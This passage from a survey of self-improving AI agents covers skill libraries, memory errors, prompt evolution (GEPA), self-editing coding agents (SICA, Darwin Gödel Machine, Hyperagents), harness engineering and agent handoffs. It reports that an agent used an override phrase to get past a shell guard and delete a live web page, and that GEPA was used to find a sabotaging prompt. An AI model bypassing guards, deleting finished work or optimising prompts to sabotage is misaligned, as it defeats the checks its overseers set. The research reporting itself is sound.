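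More instruction sometimes came with smaller gains. Tasks with up to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, compared with 10.1 for tasks with four or more. Skills of compact or standard length gave gains of 19 to 21.5 points, compared with only 0.7 for exhaustive documentation. These figures compare different tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks themselves.

In another condition, agents wrote their own skills before they attempted the task. They scored lower than agents with no skills, by 8.1 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 for GPT-5.5 and 11.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sometimes the agent never found the skill it had written. In other cases, writing the skill took effort away from the task, or the skill contained errors stated with confidence. This is evidence against the idea that a model can improve simply by writing down what it knows. But these agents had no earlier attempts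 to learn from, so the result doesn't contradict the gains from ReasoningBank or ACE.

A skill also has to suit the model that uses it. *Skill Transfer* (2026) describes a method that compares how a strong and a weak agent carry out the same skill, then spells out the steps the weak agent misses. The rewritten skills helped four weaker agents across three benchmarks, but did little where the model lacked the underlying ability. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) likewise concludes that a skill can specify what a weak model should do, but "getting it done depends on the model".

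Results from different SkillsBench papers may not be directly comparable. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that earlier studies used versions with 85 or 86 tasks, and that some of the shared tasks have changed since.

### When a relevant skill causes a failure

Even expert-selected skills made results worse on 13 of the 87 tasks in SkillsBench. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) investigated how this happens. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 on the same tasks with different skills or none, keeping everything else the same. They flagged cases where a run with a skill failed but a run without it, or with a similar skill, passed. They also flagged cases where the run passed but used more tokens and more time, with at least one of the two more than doubling. Because results can differ by chance from run to run, they inspected the 665 flagged cases by hand and kept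 307.

Of these, 125 were failures and 182 were cases of excessive cost. Only 2 of the failures came from a skill that plainly didn't apply to the task. In 82, the skill was on the right topic but led the agent to get a required element wrong or leave it out. For example, one task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent with the skill divided net exports by GDP but didn't multiply by 100. In another 24 failures, the agent put its work in the wrong place.

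The most common reason for excessive cost was too much checking. Skills often contain checklists, and agents treated optional items as compulsory. These counts don't measure how often skills do harm in ordinary use, because Dong and colleagues were searching for failures.

Memories can mislead in a similar way. In one case reported in *G-Skill* (2026), a shopper asked for a blue item, and the system retrieved a record of an earlier purchase in which the agent had bought the wine-coloured version and received a good rating. The new agent also bought the wine-coloured one, although blue was available on the page. In a simulated household, an agent looking for an apple went back to an empty countertop because the retrieved record mentioned an apple there. Each record was similar to the new task, but the agent copied a detail that applied only to the old one.

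Sometimes the search returns the wrong item. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents chose the right skill much less reliably when the library also held similar-looking ones. Choosing the right skill didn't guarantee success, and a related skill was sometimes useful too. Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the relevant skills, but each task came with its own small set. Public collections held about 2 million skills when Li and colleagues counted, and *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) lists a benchmark with libraries of up to 200,000.

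### How errors build up in a shared library

A wrong lesson in a shared store can do more damage than one agent misreading a record, because it can spoil many tasks instead of one and can also influence the lessons that agents write next.

*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) measured the effect of ordinary errors in the material that agents learn from. ACE and two other methods improved the average score on six benchmarks by 2.6 to 6.5 points with clean material, but kept only 25.5% to 42.1% of that gain when the material contained errors. Ouyang and colleagues had found ReasoningBank much more robust. Their judge was right about success or failure only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, yet results barely changed when they simulated accuracies between 70% and 90%. The findings may differ because the simulation changed only the verdicts and left the trajectories accurate,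 whereas errors in the evidence itself did the most damage in the later study.

Agents can also draw wrong lessons from accurate records. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that agents sometimes grouped experiences that only looked alike and then wrote a general rule for all of them.

Other lessons are correct at first and then go out of date. If a website moves its order history, a note with the old location sends every later agent to the wrong page. ReasoningBank only adds entries, so the old note would stay. ACE's counts could show that the note is wrong, but only after some agents had followed it. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), where the available tools change over time, no memory method helped teams of agents retain their earlier performance better than a team without memory. The team without memory had forgotten little, so there was little room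 to improve.

Shang and colleagues studied what happens when a skill library keeps growing. Their agent, running on the model Hy3, worked through 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 in five rounds. After each round, it wrote new skills based on what it had done. One version added every new skill to the library, and another added only those that passed a series of checks. With three handwritten skills and no learning, the agent solved 46% of the tasks.

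| Round | Skills, no checks | Tasks solved | Skills, with checks | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 48% | 5 | 52% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 15 | 58% |
| 3 | 105 | 62% | 25 | 62% |
| 4 | 141 | 52% | 30 | 68% |
| 5 | 179 | 50% | 37 | 72% |

Without checks, the agent lost most of its gains after the third round. Shang and colleagues then identified and deleted eight harmful skills, but this raised the success rate only from 50% to 52%. They attribute this to the agent having the existing skills in its context when it wrote new ones, which passed on their flaws. In round 3, for instance, the agent wrote a faulty skill for resolving git conflicts, and in round 4 it drew on that skill to write two more, for merging and rebasing code. Those two remained after the original was deleted, and the agent still failed four of seven git tasks.

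Deleting the harmful skills and everything that descended from them recovered just over half of the loss. The damage can be undone, though Shang and colleagues call it irreversible. A library is a collection of text files, so restoring a saved copy from round 3 would bring back the best version, but it would also remove any good skills written since. Removing only the damage is harder, especially because existing libraries don't record which skills the agent could see when it wrote a new one. Some of the loss remained even after the full deletion, which suggests that inherited flaws were not the only problem. The agent may also have had trouble picking out useful advice with well over 100 skills in its context at once.

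The checks are meant to stop bad skills before agents can copy them. Each new skill must have the right format, must not lower the success rate on a separate set of 14 tasks, and must pass a model's review for invented facts and contradictions. The system then adds the skill to the active set only if the set performs better with it. Leaving out the trial on separate tasks lowered the final result by 10 points. Leaving out the test of the whole set lowered it by 8, so skills that pass the individual checks can still do harm together.

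The figures are uncertain. The drop from 62% to 50% is six tasks out of 50, and the margins of error are about 30 points wide. The agent was also tested on the same 50 tasks it had learned from. On 25 tasks it had not learned from, the checked library raised Hy3's success rate from 32% to 44%, and it raised the rates of four other models by 8 to 16 points. A large unchecked library can also help. On a separate test of single shell commands, all 179 skills raised the success rate from 57.5% to 65.5%, compared with 69% for the 37 checked ones.

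## Agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and control code

Agents can edit the program that runs them. Adding a skill or memory gives an agent more to read but leaves that program unchanged. Every task runs through the program, so one edit can affect every task.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into seven kinds of file. Four mainly hold text for the model: the system prompt (its standing instructions), tool descriptions, skills, and long-term memory. The other three control what happens during a run: the tools' code, the settings for any helper agents, and *middleware*, code that runs before or after each call to the model or a tool and can change what passes through.

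The same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists results from the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.0% of them in Claude Code and 81.8% in the ForgeCode harness, though the researchers couldn't reproduce the higher figure from ForgeCode's public code. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved between 13.9% and 35.5% in human-designed harnesses. Some harnesses may use more computation per task, so better design may not explain the whole gap.

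### One edit and its effect on a task

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must write a program that renders a scene and saves the picture to a file. The grader checks only that file. In the fourth round of an experiment by Lin and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-5.4 failed both of its attempts. Each time, it rendered the right picture, checked it, and then ran a cleanup command that deleted it along with some scratch files.

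The agent's instructions already advised against destroying finished work. For the fifth round, a second agent added clearer instructions and also edited the shell tool that the first agent uses to run commands. When a final check succeeds, the new code records which files the check used. If a later command would delete one of those files, the tool blocks the command and returns an error that names the file.

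In the next two attempts, the agent rendered the picture, checked it and again tried to delete it. The tool blocked the deletion each time, the agent finished without retrying it, and both attempts passed. The model still made the same mistake, but the harness now stopped it from ruining the result.

The agent could override the guard by adding a special phrase to a command. In round seven, it did this on another task and deleted a web page it had just put online. The editing agent then removed the override for finished work, and the agent passed the web task in both attempts, up from neither.

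### GEPA: rewriting prompts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, published in July 2025, leave the code alone and edit only prompts. GEPA needs a system with at least one prompt, some example tasks and a way to score the results. It sets aside some of the examples for choosing between versions and learns from the rest. It then repeats five steps until it has used up its budget:

1. Pick one version of the system from a pool, and one of its prompts.
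2. Run that version on a few tasks and record what the model wrote, the scores, and any explanation from the grader, such as an error message.
3. Give the record to a model, which works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same tasks, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
5. Otherwise, score it on all the tasks set aside for choosing, and add it to the pool.

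At the end, GEPA returns the version with the best average on the tasks set aside.

In one system that answers questions by searching twice, the original prompt for the second search was only an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first result. The evolved prompt includes an explanation that the first search often covers only part of the question, and an instruction to use the second to search for what is missing. For example, if the first document gives the population of a parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

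To pick a version in step 1, GEPA finds the best score on each task and keeps every version that achieves one, unless another version is at least as good on all tasks and better on some. It then picks one of these at random, favouring versions that lead on more tasks. If version A leads on six tasks out of ten and version B on the other four, GEPA picks B 40% of the time even if its average is lower, so later versions can build on what B does well. Always picking the version with the best average could use the whole search budget on small changes to one idea. On four benchmarks with the model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best average.

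Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9 and GPT-4.1 Mini's from 53.0 to 65.2. Training Qwen3 8B's weights by reinforcement learning raised its average to only 48.9, although it used 24,000 runs per benchmark and GEPA averaged about 3,900. But reinforcement learning scored higher on one of the two maths benchmarks, with 38.0 to GEPA's 32.0. The prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points.

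The same loop can make a system worse if people reverse the score. Agrawal and colleagues had GEPA search for a prompt that lowered GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a maths competition while still describing the task correctly. The resulting prompt mixed the instructions with trivia about honey and the Nile, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most cases the model copied the placeholder for the final answer instead of filling it in.

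### Two coding agents that edit themselves

A harness is a program, so an agent that can write code can edit its own harness. Two systems from spring 2025 did this and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects that human reviewers judged solvable.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, published in April, built an agent called SICA that ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini for some of the reasoning. In each round, the system tests the current agent and stores its code and results in an archive. The best agent so far then reads the archive, chooses an improvement and writes the next agent. "Best" means the highest value of a formula that the researchers set:

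U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

The formula caps cost at $10 per task, and the system halves U if the agent runs out of time. An agent that solves a task for $2 in 120 seconds gets 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.85. An agent that fails immediately at no cost gets 0.5, about the same as one that succeeds but costs $10 and takes almost 300 seconds. With different weights, the system might have chosen different agents to build on.

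At first, SICA could change a file only by rewriting all of it. It soon wrote tools that changed only the relevant lines, and in round 9 it added one that finds where a program defines a name. Its success rate on 50 SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to a high of 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000. The rise was uneven: 38% in round 4, 27% in round 8, 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13, and then 53% and 51%. Because 53% is the highest of 16 noisy scores, it probably overstates SICA's success rate somewhat.

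SICA gained little on difficult maths and science questions. On its own, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on the two tests, but the first version of the agent averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that crude reasoning aids in the harness can interrupt a model that has already learned to reason, so adding to a harness can also make the agent worse.

A month later came the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. (This is a different team from the one that built ACE.) The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a practical agent, so the DGM tests its changes. It starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

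1. Choose a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. Have a model read the parent's code and logs and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on a further 140 if it ranks among the best two and solves over 40%.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

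SICA always builds on its best agent, but the DGM can return to any agent in its archive. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a successor to the DGM, use a similar rule for choosing parents and give the formula:

weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the agent's score, m is the average score of the best three agents, and n is the number of working children the agent already has. If m is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.5 and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while an agent that scores 0.4 and has none gets 0.27. The weaker agent is therefore almost three times as likely to be the next parent.

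In 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. Two ancestors of the final agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A system that kept only improvements would have discarded both. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the newest working agent, and found that one bad edit made later progress harder. When the original agent did all the editing, gains tapered off early.

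The DGM's edits also helped with other models and on another benchmark. The final agent raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. On Polyglot, a multi-language coding benchmark that wasn't used in its development, it scored 28.9%, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. However, some of the edits make the agent attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. This is test-time scaling built into the harness, so some of the gain comes from using more computation on each task.

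In 2026, Lin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a harness with only a shell tool, and it beat both systems' scores by solving 75.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The 2025 systems were tested on only parts of the benchmark, but the gap is large enough to show that a newer model in a bare harness did better than an older model in a harness that agents had spent weeks improving.

Newer models also seem to be better at editing harnesses. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a test of this ability, found that they generally achieve larger improvements.

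The DGM has several successors. According to Ren and colleagues, the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search using the results of both an agent and its descendants, and Live-SWE-agent changes its tools while working on a task.

### Learning from the full record

To choose a useful edit, an agent needs to know why earlier versions failed. In Meta-Harness, published in March 2026, the editor is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. It has a folder with the code, scores and complete logs of every harness it has tried. It can start from any of them or combine several, with no fixed rule for selecting among them. In the most demanding setting, it opened a median of 82 files per round.

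Lee, Nair and colleagues tested how much the logs mattered on a text-classification task. Given only the code and scores, the editor produced harnesses with a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries of the logs raised the median only to 34.9%, but access to the logs themselves raised it to 50.0%. On test cases withheld from the editor, the chosen harness reached 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for ACE, and added less than a quarter as much text to the model's context as ACE did.

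Meta-Harness also scored 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2 with Opus 4.6, slightly higher than the better of its two starting harnesses, which scored 74.7%. This result is weaker evidence because the search used the same 89 tasks as the final test.

### Agentic Harness Engineering: edits with predictions

Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), the system that wrote the shell guard, requires a prediction with every edit. GPT-5.4 does the tasks, analyses the logs and edits the harness. Each round works as follows:

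1. Run the current harness twice on each of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks.
2. Compare the results with the predictions from the previous round, and undo edits that didn't work.
3. Have an agent study the logs and write a report on why each task failed or succeeded.
4. Have another agent edit the harness. For each edit, it records the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break.
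5. Save each edit separately, so that the next round can undo one without losing the others.

AHE's ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for OpenAI's Codex harness. AHE searched and tested on the same tasks, and 77.0% was the best of its ten rounds, so the true gain may be smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, the finished harness solved only two more problems out of 500 than the bare one, but used 12% fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench, it raised the success rates of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, which suggests that its edits weren't specific to GPT-5.4.

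Lin and colleagues then added parts of the finished harness to the original one at a time.

| Harness | All 89 tasks | 55 medium tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7% | 78.2% | 51.7% |
| With new memory only | 75.3% | 83.6% | 63.3% |
| With new tools only | 73.0% | 87.3% | 46.7% |
| With new middleware only | 71.9% | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| With new system prompt only | 67.4% | 78.2% | 46.7% |
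| With all four | 77.0% | 88.2% | 53.3% |

Together, the four changes added 7.3 points, less than the 8.8-point sum of their separate effects. On their own, the new memory, tools and middleware added 5.6, 3.3 and 2.2 points, and the new prompt took away 2.3.

On hard tasks, the new memory alone did better than the complete harness. Lin and colleagues explain that the memory, middleware and prompt all push the agent to check its finished work, so when all three are combined, repeated checks use up the time on long tasks. The shell guard that saved the picture also made the agent stop too early on some hard tasks. More than half of the tasks are of medium difficulty, so the loop could raise its overall score while giving up some possible gains on hard ones.

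A second limit is that the editor was much worse at predicting damage than fixes. About 34% of the fixes it predicted happened, compared with 6.5% for random guesses, and it predicted about half of all the fixes that occurred. Over nine rounds, it warned 43 times that a task was at risk, and only 5 of those warnings came true. Another 40 times, a task got worse without any warning.

Some of these changes were probably due to chance, since the agent had only two attempts at each task per round. But another plausible reason damage is harder to predict is that the log of a failed task shows what needs fixing, while the log of a successful one doesn't show which parts of the harness it depended on. The editor's list of risks is therefore a poor guide to what to retest, so a loop like this needs to rerun all the tasks after each round of edits.

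### What people still decide

In all these systems, people choose the model and decide how much of the improvement process the agents can change.

| System | What agents can edit | Where the next edit starts | What people fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompts | A random version that leads on some task | The loop, the scoring and the rule for choosing versions |
| SICA | The agent's own code | The best agent so far | The loop, the tests and the formula for "best" |
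| DGM | The agent's own code | A random agent, favouring high scores and few children | The loop, the tests, the choice of parents and the instructions for proposing changes |
| Meta-Harness | The harness for a task | Wherever the editor chooses | The loop, the scoring and the editor itself |
| AHE | Seven kinds of harness file | The latest version, minus failed edits | The loop, the grader, the model's settings and the editor's instructions |
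| Hyperagents | The agent that does the tasks and the one that improves it | A random agent, as in the DGM | The loop, the tests, the budget and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |

Some of these limits prevent cheating. AHE's editor can't change the grader, switch to another model or give the model more time to reason, because each of these could raise the score without improving the harness.

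SICA and the DGM already edit part of their own improvement process, because the agent that does the tasks also writes the next version. This works when the tasks involve coding, since a better coder should also be better at editing the agent's code. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at editing its code. The DGM also relies on fixed instructions for proposing changes, which people wrote with coding in mind.

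*Hyperagents*, first published in March 2026, removes these two restrictions. It combines an agent that does the tasks and an *improver* that edits both the agent and itself into one program. The improver starts with a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names the 2025 Gödel Agent as another system that can edit its own method of improvement.

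Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had the system predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and design rewards to train a simulated robot. The improver gave itself a record of scores across generations and a memory for its conclusions. In one entry, it wrote that generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them.

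To test whether the improver had got better, the researchers moved it to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. They stopped it from editing itself and gave it 50 rounds to improve the agent that did the grading. The median accuracy of the best grader rose from 0 to 63%. With the original improver, it stayed at 0. Moving the improver without its old task agent gave 62%, and moving only the task agent gave 10%. The gain therefore came from a better process for making improvements, which Wu and colleagues require for recursion.

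The zeros make the difference look larger than it is. The first grader scored 0 because its answers weren't in the required format, so the original improver may have failed mainly at fixing the format. The advantage also shrank when improvers could edit themselves during the new task. After 200 rounds, the experienced improver reached 64% and one that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Experience with other tasks gave the system a head start, but the experiment doesn't show that this experience raised the score it eventually reached.

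## What is lost and kept when one agent hands over to the next

The improver in *Hyperagents* kept notes on earlier generations and used them to choose its next change. Such notes are much shorter than the work they describe, so some of what one agent learns may never reach the next.

### Taking over an unfinished coding task

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much a single handoff hinders work on real programming problems. An agent running on Qwen3.6-27B started 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the researchers interrupted it at up to three points: after its first edit to the code, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. Successor agents then took over each of the resulting 181 partly finished projects. They started from the same files under four conditions: with no account of the earlier work, with the complete log, with a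 free-form summary, or with a structured note that had fixed fields for details such as changed files and test results.

The table gives the share of tasks solved and the median number of steps, counting both the model's actions and the results it got back.

| Successor model | No account | Complete log | Summary | Structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 steps | 52.5%, 41 steps | 51.4%, 53 steps | 50.8%, 55 steps |
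| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 steps | 49.2%, 21 steps | 44.2%, 33 steps | 43.6%, 39 steps |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 steps | 49.2%, 73 steps | 43.6%, 123 steps | 44.8%, 125 steps |

Successors given any account of the earlier work took 20% to 59% fewer steps and read 42% to 63% fewer tokens in total than those given none, even though the complete log made the opening prompt almost nine times as long as a note did. The effect on results was smaller. Summaries and notes raised the share of solved tasks by 1.1 to 10.5 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant only for Devstral. In 61 of the 181 projects, the first agent had already solved the task, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. On the 110 that still needed work, successors without an account solved 13.6% to 23.6%, and those with the most helpful kind of account solved 23.6% to 28.2%.

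The effect of a handoff on results may be small because a successor can still read the original problem description and the code. If it doesn't know why a file changed, it can run the tests and find out. Handoffs probably matter more when agents have to discover the rules of the task for themselves.

### Worlds with hidden rules

When a handoff fails on a real task, it is hard to tell whether the writer left out something it knew or never knew it. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by building 56 small text-based worlds with known rules. In one *life*, an agent reads a screen of text, replies with one to five short actions and reads the result. The life ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a fatal rule. Nobody tells the agent the goal. A row of five marks shows its progress, and its score is the highest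 mark it reaches.

One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials by whether they are off, dim, bright or blinking. One button starts a timed operation. The other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move first. If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops. Four completions reach the goal. The screen doesn't display these rules, so the agent has to infer them from how the lamps react and when its lives end.

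Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Consecutive lives use different versions, so the next agent can reuse a rule but not a memorised route. For each world, Liu also prepared a list of the rules, made up of five to eight facts, and a note that states them all in at most 300 characters. This note was enough for the model used to vet the worlds to reach the goal in 95.8% of lives, compared with 0.6% without it.

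### One agent with eight lives, or eight agents with one each

Liu compared six conditions. Two consist of single lives, which show how well a model does with no information (Solo) and with all the rules (Oracle). The other four are sequences of eight lives, and all four use the same versions of a world in the same order.

| Condition | What the agent starts each life with | What the writer of the next note can read |
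|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
| Oracle | The prepared note with all the rules | No note |
| Relay | A note of up to 300 characters | The previous note and the writer's own life |
| Compaction relay | A note of up to 300 characters | The same, plus the records of all earlier lives |
| Record relay | The records of all earlier lives | No note |
| Memory | Its own full history, since one agent plays all eight lives | No note |

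In each of the three relays, a new agent plays each life. The records contain the screens and the actions but not the agents' reasoning. For the sequences, the scores below are averages over lives 5 to 8, when agents have had time to learn. The *handoff loss* is the Memory score minus the Relay score. Small discrepancies in the table come from rounding. The last column shows how many lives the single agent needed to match the eighth agent in the chain.

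| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Handoff loss | Equivalent lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 0.44 | 4.0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 0.64 | 4.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 0.67 | 3.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 0.59 | 2.5 |
| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 0.43 | 3.0 |

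Every model scored higher in the chain than in Solo, so the notes clearly helped, and on average the chains were still improving in the eighth life. But all six models learned less in the chain than a single agent did. For four of them, eight agents got about as far as one agent did in four lives. The loss was between 19% and 48% of what the single agent had gained from experience.

A model that learns more doesn't necessarily pass on a larger share of what it learned. With full memory, gpt-5.6-luna gained more than gpt-6-luna, but it lost 48% of its gain in the chain, while gpt-6-luna lost 30%.

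The worlds are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't expect the size of the loss to carry over to real work such as software engineering. The code isn't public, so other researchers would have to build their own worlds to check the results.

### Where the loss comes from

Relay differs from Memory in three ways: the agent changes, its history shrinks to 300 characters, and each writer works from an earlier note. To separate these effects, Liu ran all four sequences on the ten worlds where each model's loss was largest. For gpt-6.1-sol, the average scores were 1.65 in Relay, 3.47 in Compaction relay, 4.29 in Record relay and 4.24 in Memory. Neighbouring conditions in this order differ in only one respect, so the differences between them add up to the whole loss:

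4.24 − 1.65 = (3.47 − 1.65) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (4.24 − 4.29)

2.59 = 1.82 + 0.82 − 0.05

The largest part of the loss, 1.82 marks, comes from *repeated compression*, in which agents summarise a summary and never see the original records. Another 0.82 comes from compressing the full records once into 300 characters. Changing the agent made almost no difference (−0.05). A new agent with the records did about as well as the agent that had played those lives, even though the records left out the earlier agents' reasoning.

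| Model, on its ten worst worlds | Repeated compression | One compression | Change of agent | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 1.08 | 0.72 | −0.49 | 1.31 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.82 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 2.59 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 2.03 |

Writing from the full record therefore recovered 82% of the loss for gpt-6-astra and 70% for gpt-6.1-sol, but only 40% for gpt-5.6-terra, which was also worse at summarising the record. New agents running on gpt-6-astra did slightly better than the agent with full memory. This may be because an agent that has played every life holds on to its early theories, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

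These figures overstate the typical loss because they come from the worlds where it was largest. Across all 56 worlds, writing from the record raised gpt-6.1-sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost, or 61%.

### Why the record helps more than better instructions

Liu also measured what the notes contained by having a model answer multiple-choice questions about a world's rules from the note alone. In gpt-6.1-sol's relays, the share of facts stated correctly rose from 30% in the first note to 50% by the fifth, then stopped rising.

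In these chains, a fact that was right in one note was also right in the next 89% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. These rates roughly explain the plateau. When a note contains half of the facts, the next handoff loses 11% of them and adds 14% of the missing ones, so losses and gains nearly cancel, as in the earlier retention formula.

An invented example shows why missing facts tend to stay missing. In the second life, a lamp blinks and the dial works at 4. In the fifth life, the lamp is dim and the dial works at 2. Either observation alone looks like a detail of one life, but together they suggest that the lamp shows the right setting. The second agent has no reason to use part of its 300 characters on a detail it can't explain, so the fifth agent has nothing to compare its observation with. A writer with all the records can compare the two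 lives and find the rule.

The notes in Compaction relay support this explanation. On 12 worlds, including the ten worst, gpt-6.1-sol's late notes had 47% of the facts right when the writer had the records and 24% when it didn't. With the records, a fact missing from one note was also twice as likely to appear in the next (16% versus 8%).

Different instructions can't restore evidence that the writer has never seen. Liu tried several on gpt-6.1-sol's ten worst worlds, with these average scores:

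| Request to the writer | 300 characters | 600 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a note for the next player | 1.65 | 2.48 | 3.83 | 3.65 |
| Revise the inherited note | 1.98 | – | – | – |
| List what is confirmed, ruled out and still open | 1.57 | 1.95 | – | – |
| Mark what has been verified and record what is unexplained | – | – | 3.49 | – |
| Write a note for the next player, with access to all records | 3.47 | – | 3.47 | – |

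None of the new requests helped much, and at 600 and 1,500 characters they did worse than the plain request. Longer notes helped a lot, probably because they had room for observations that the writer couldn't yet explain. An ordinary relay with 1,500-character notes recovered 84% of the loss, more than a 300-character note written from the full record did. The damage from repeated compression therefore depends on note length, and it may be small when notes can be long, at least on tasks as simple as these.

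Liu recommends keeping the raw record and giving it to whoever writes the next summary, which "costs storage, not context". That is true for the agent that does the next task, but the summary writer still has to read the record. This is easy after eight short lives, but the record of the nearly 2,000 sessions in Carlini's compiler project would be far too long for any context window, so the writer would have to search it. The editor in Meta-Harness searched its logs in this way, and it too did much better with complete logs than with summaries.

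### Why stronger models lose on harder worlds

The loss should be largest on worlds that a model can learn only by combining several lives. If a model can work out a world in one life, it can state the rules in its first note, so there is little to lose along the chain. There is also little to lose when a model can't work out the world even with full memory, because it has nothing to hand over.

The results for gpt-6.1-sol broadly fit. It lost 0.03 marks on the 13 worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, 0.62 on the 20 that it solved in the third or fourth, and 1.01 on the 23 that it solved later or never. It lost the most, 2.23 marks, in the machine worlds, where an agent has to compare several settings to learn what an indicator means. It lost no more than 0.22 in the grid, care and trade worlds, where a single life reveals more.

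The four weaker models lost only 0.2 to 0.7 marks in the machine worlds, because they learned little there even with full memory. They lost the most in the tool, care and trade worlds, which the two strongest models found easy. A stronger model would therefore lose less on the same tasks, but the loss could return on harder ones.

### Chains of people

Liu based the design on an experiment with people, who lost much less at each handoff. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (2021), Tessler, Madeano and colleagues recruited 80 people for ten chains of eight. Each person played ten unfamiliar video games, with two lives per game, and wrote a message about each game for the next player. The text box already contained the message they had received, which they could edit or delete. Their bonus depended partly on the next player's results.

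The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. In most games, the average chain reached the same level as the average person playing alone with unlimited lives, in roughly the same total number of lives. For most of Liu's models, by contrast, a chain achieved only about as much in eight lives as a single agent did in four.

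The messages grew from a median of two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth, and about 80% of the edits added text. Players who did well made more changes to the message, while those who did badly tended to leave it alone. This helped the chains recover from weak players. Sometimes a player failed the first level of a game that the previous player had completed, and the next player then completed it.

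Several differences could explain why people lost less. Successive players met the same levels, so they could pass on a route, whereas Liu's agents met a new version each time. Many of Liu's worlds also take more than one life to work out, and the people's later messages were probably longer than 300 characters. Editing the old message instead of writing a new one seems less important, since it raised gpt-6.1-sol's score only from 1.65 to 1.98.

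The human comparison is also rough. The lone players came from an earlier experiment, and Tessler and colleagues note that these players may have explored differently because they had unlimited lives. After losing a life, they restarted at the level they had reached, while each new member of a chain had to start from the first level. This put the chains at a disadvantage, so people may pass on knowledge even better than the results suggest.

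### What iterated-learning theory predicts

In *iterated learning*, each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. Languages spread like this, and so do stories retold from memory. Smith (2025) explains in *Iterated Learning* that what passes along such a chain comes to reflect the learners' biases, so things that are easy to learn tend to spread.

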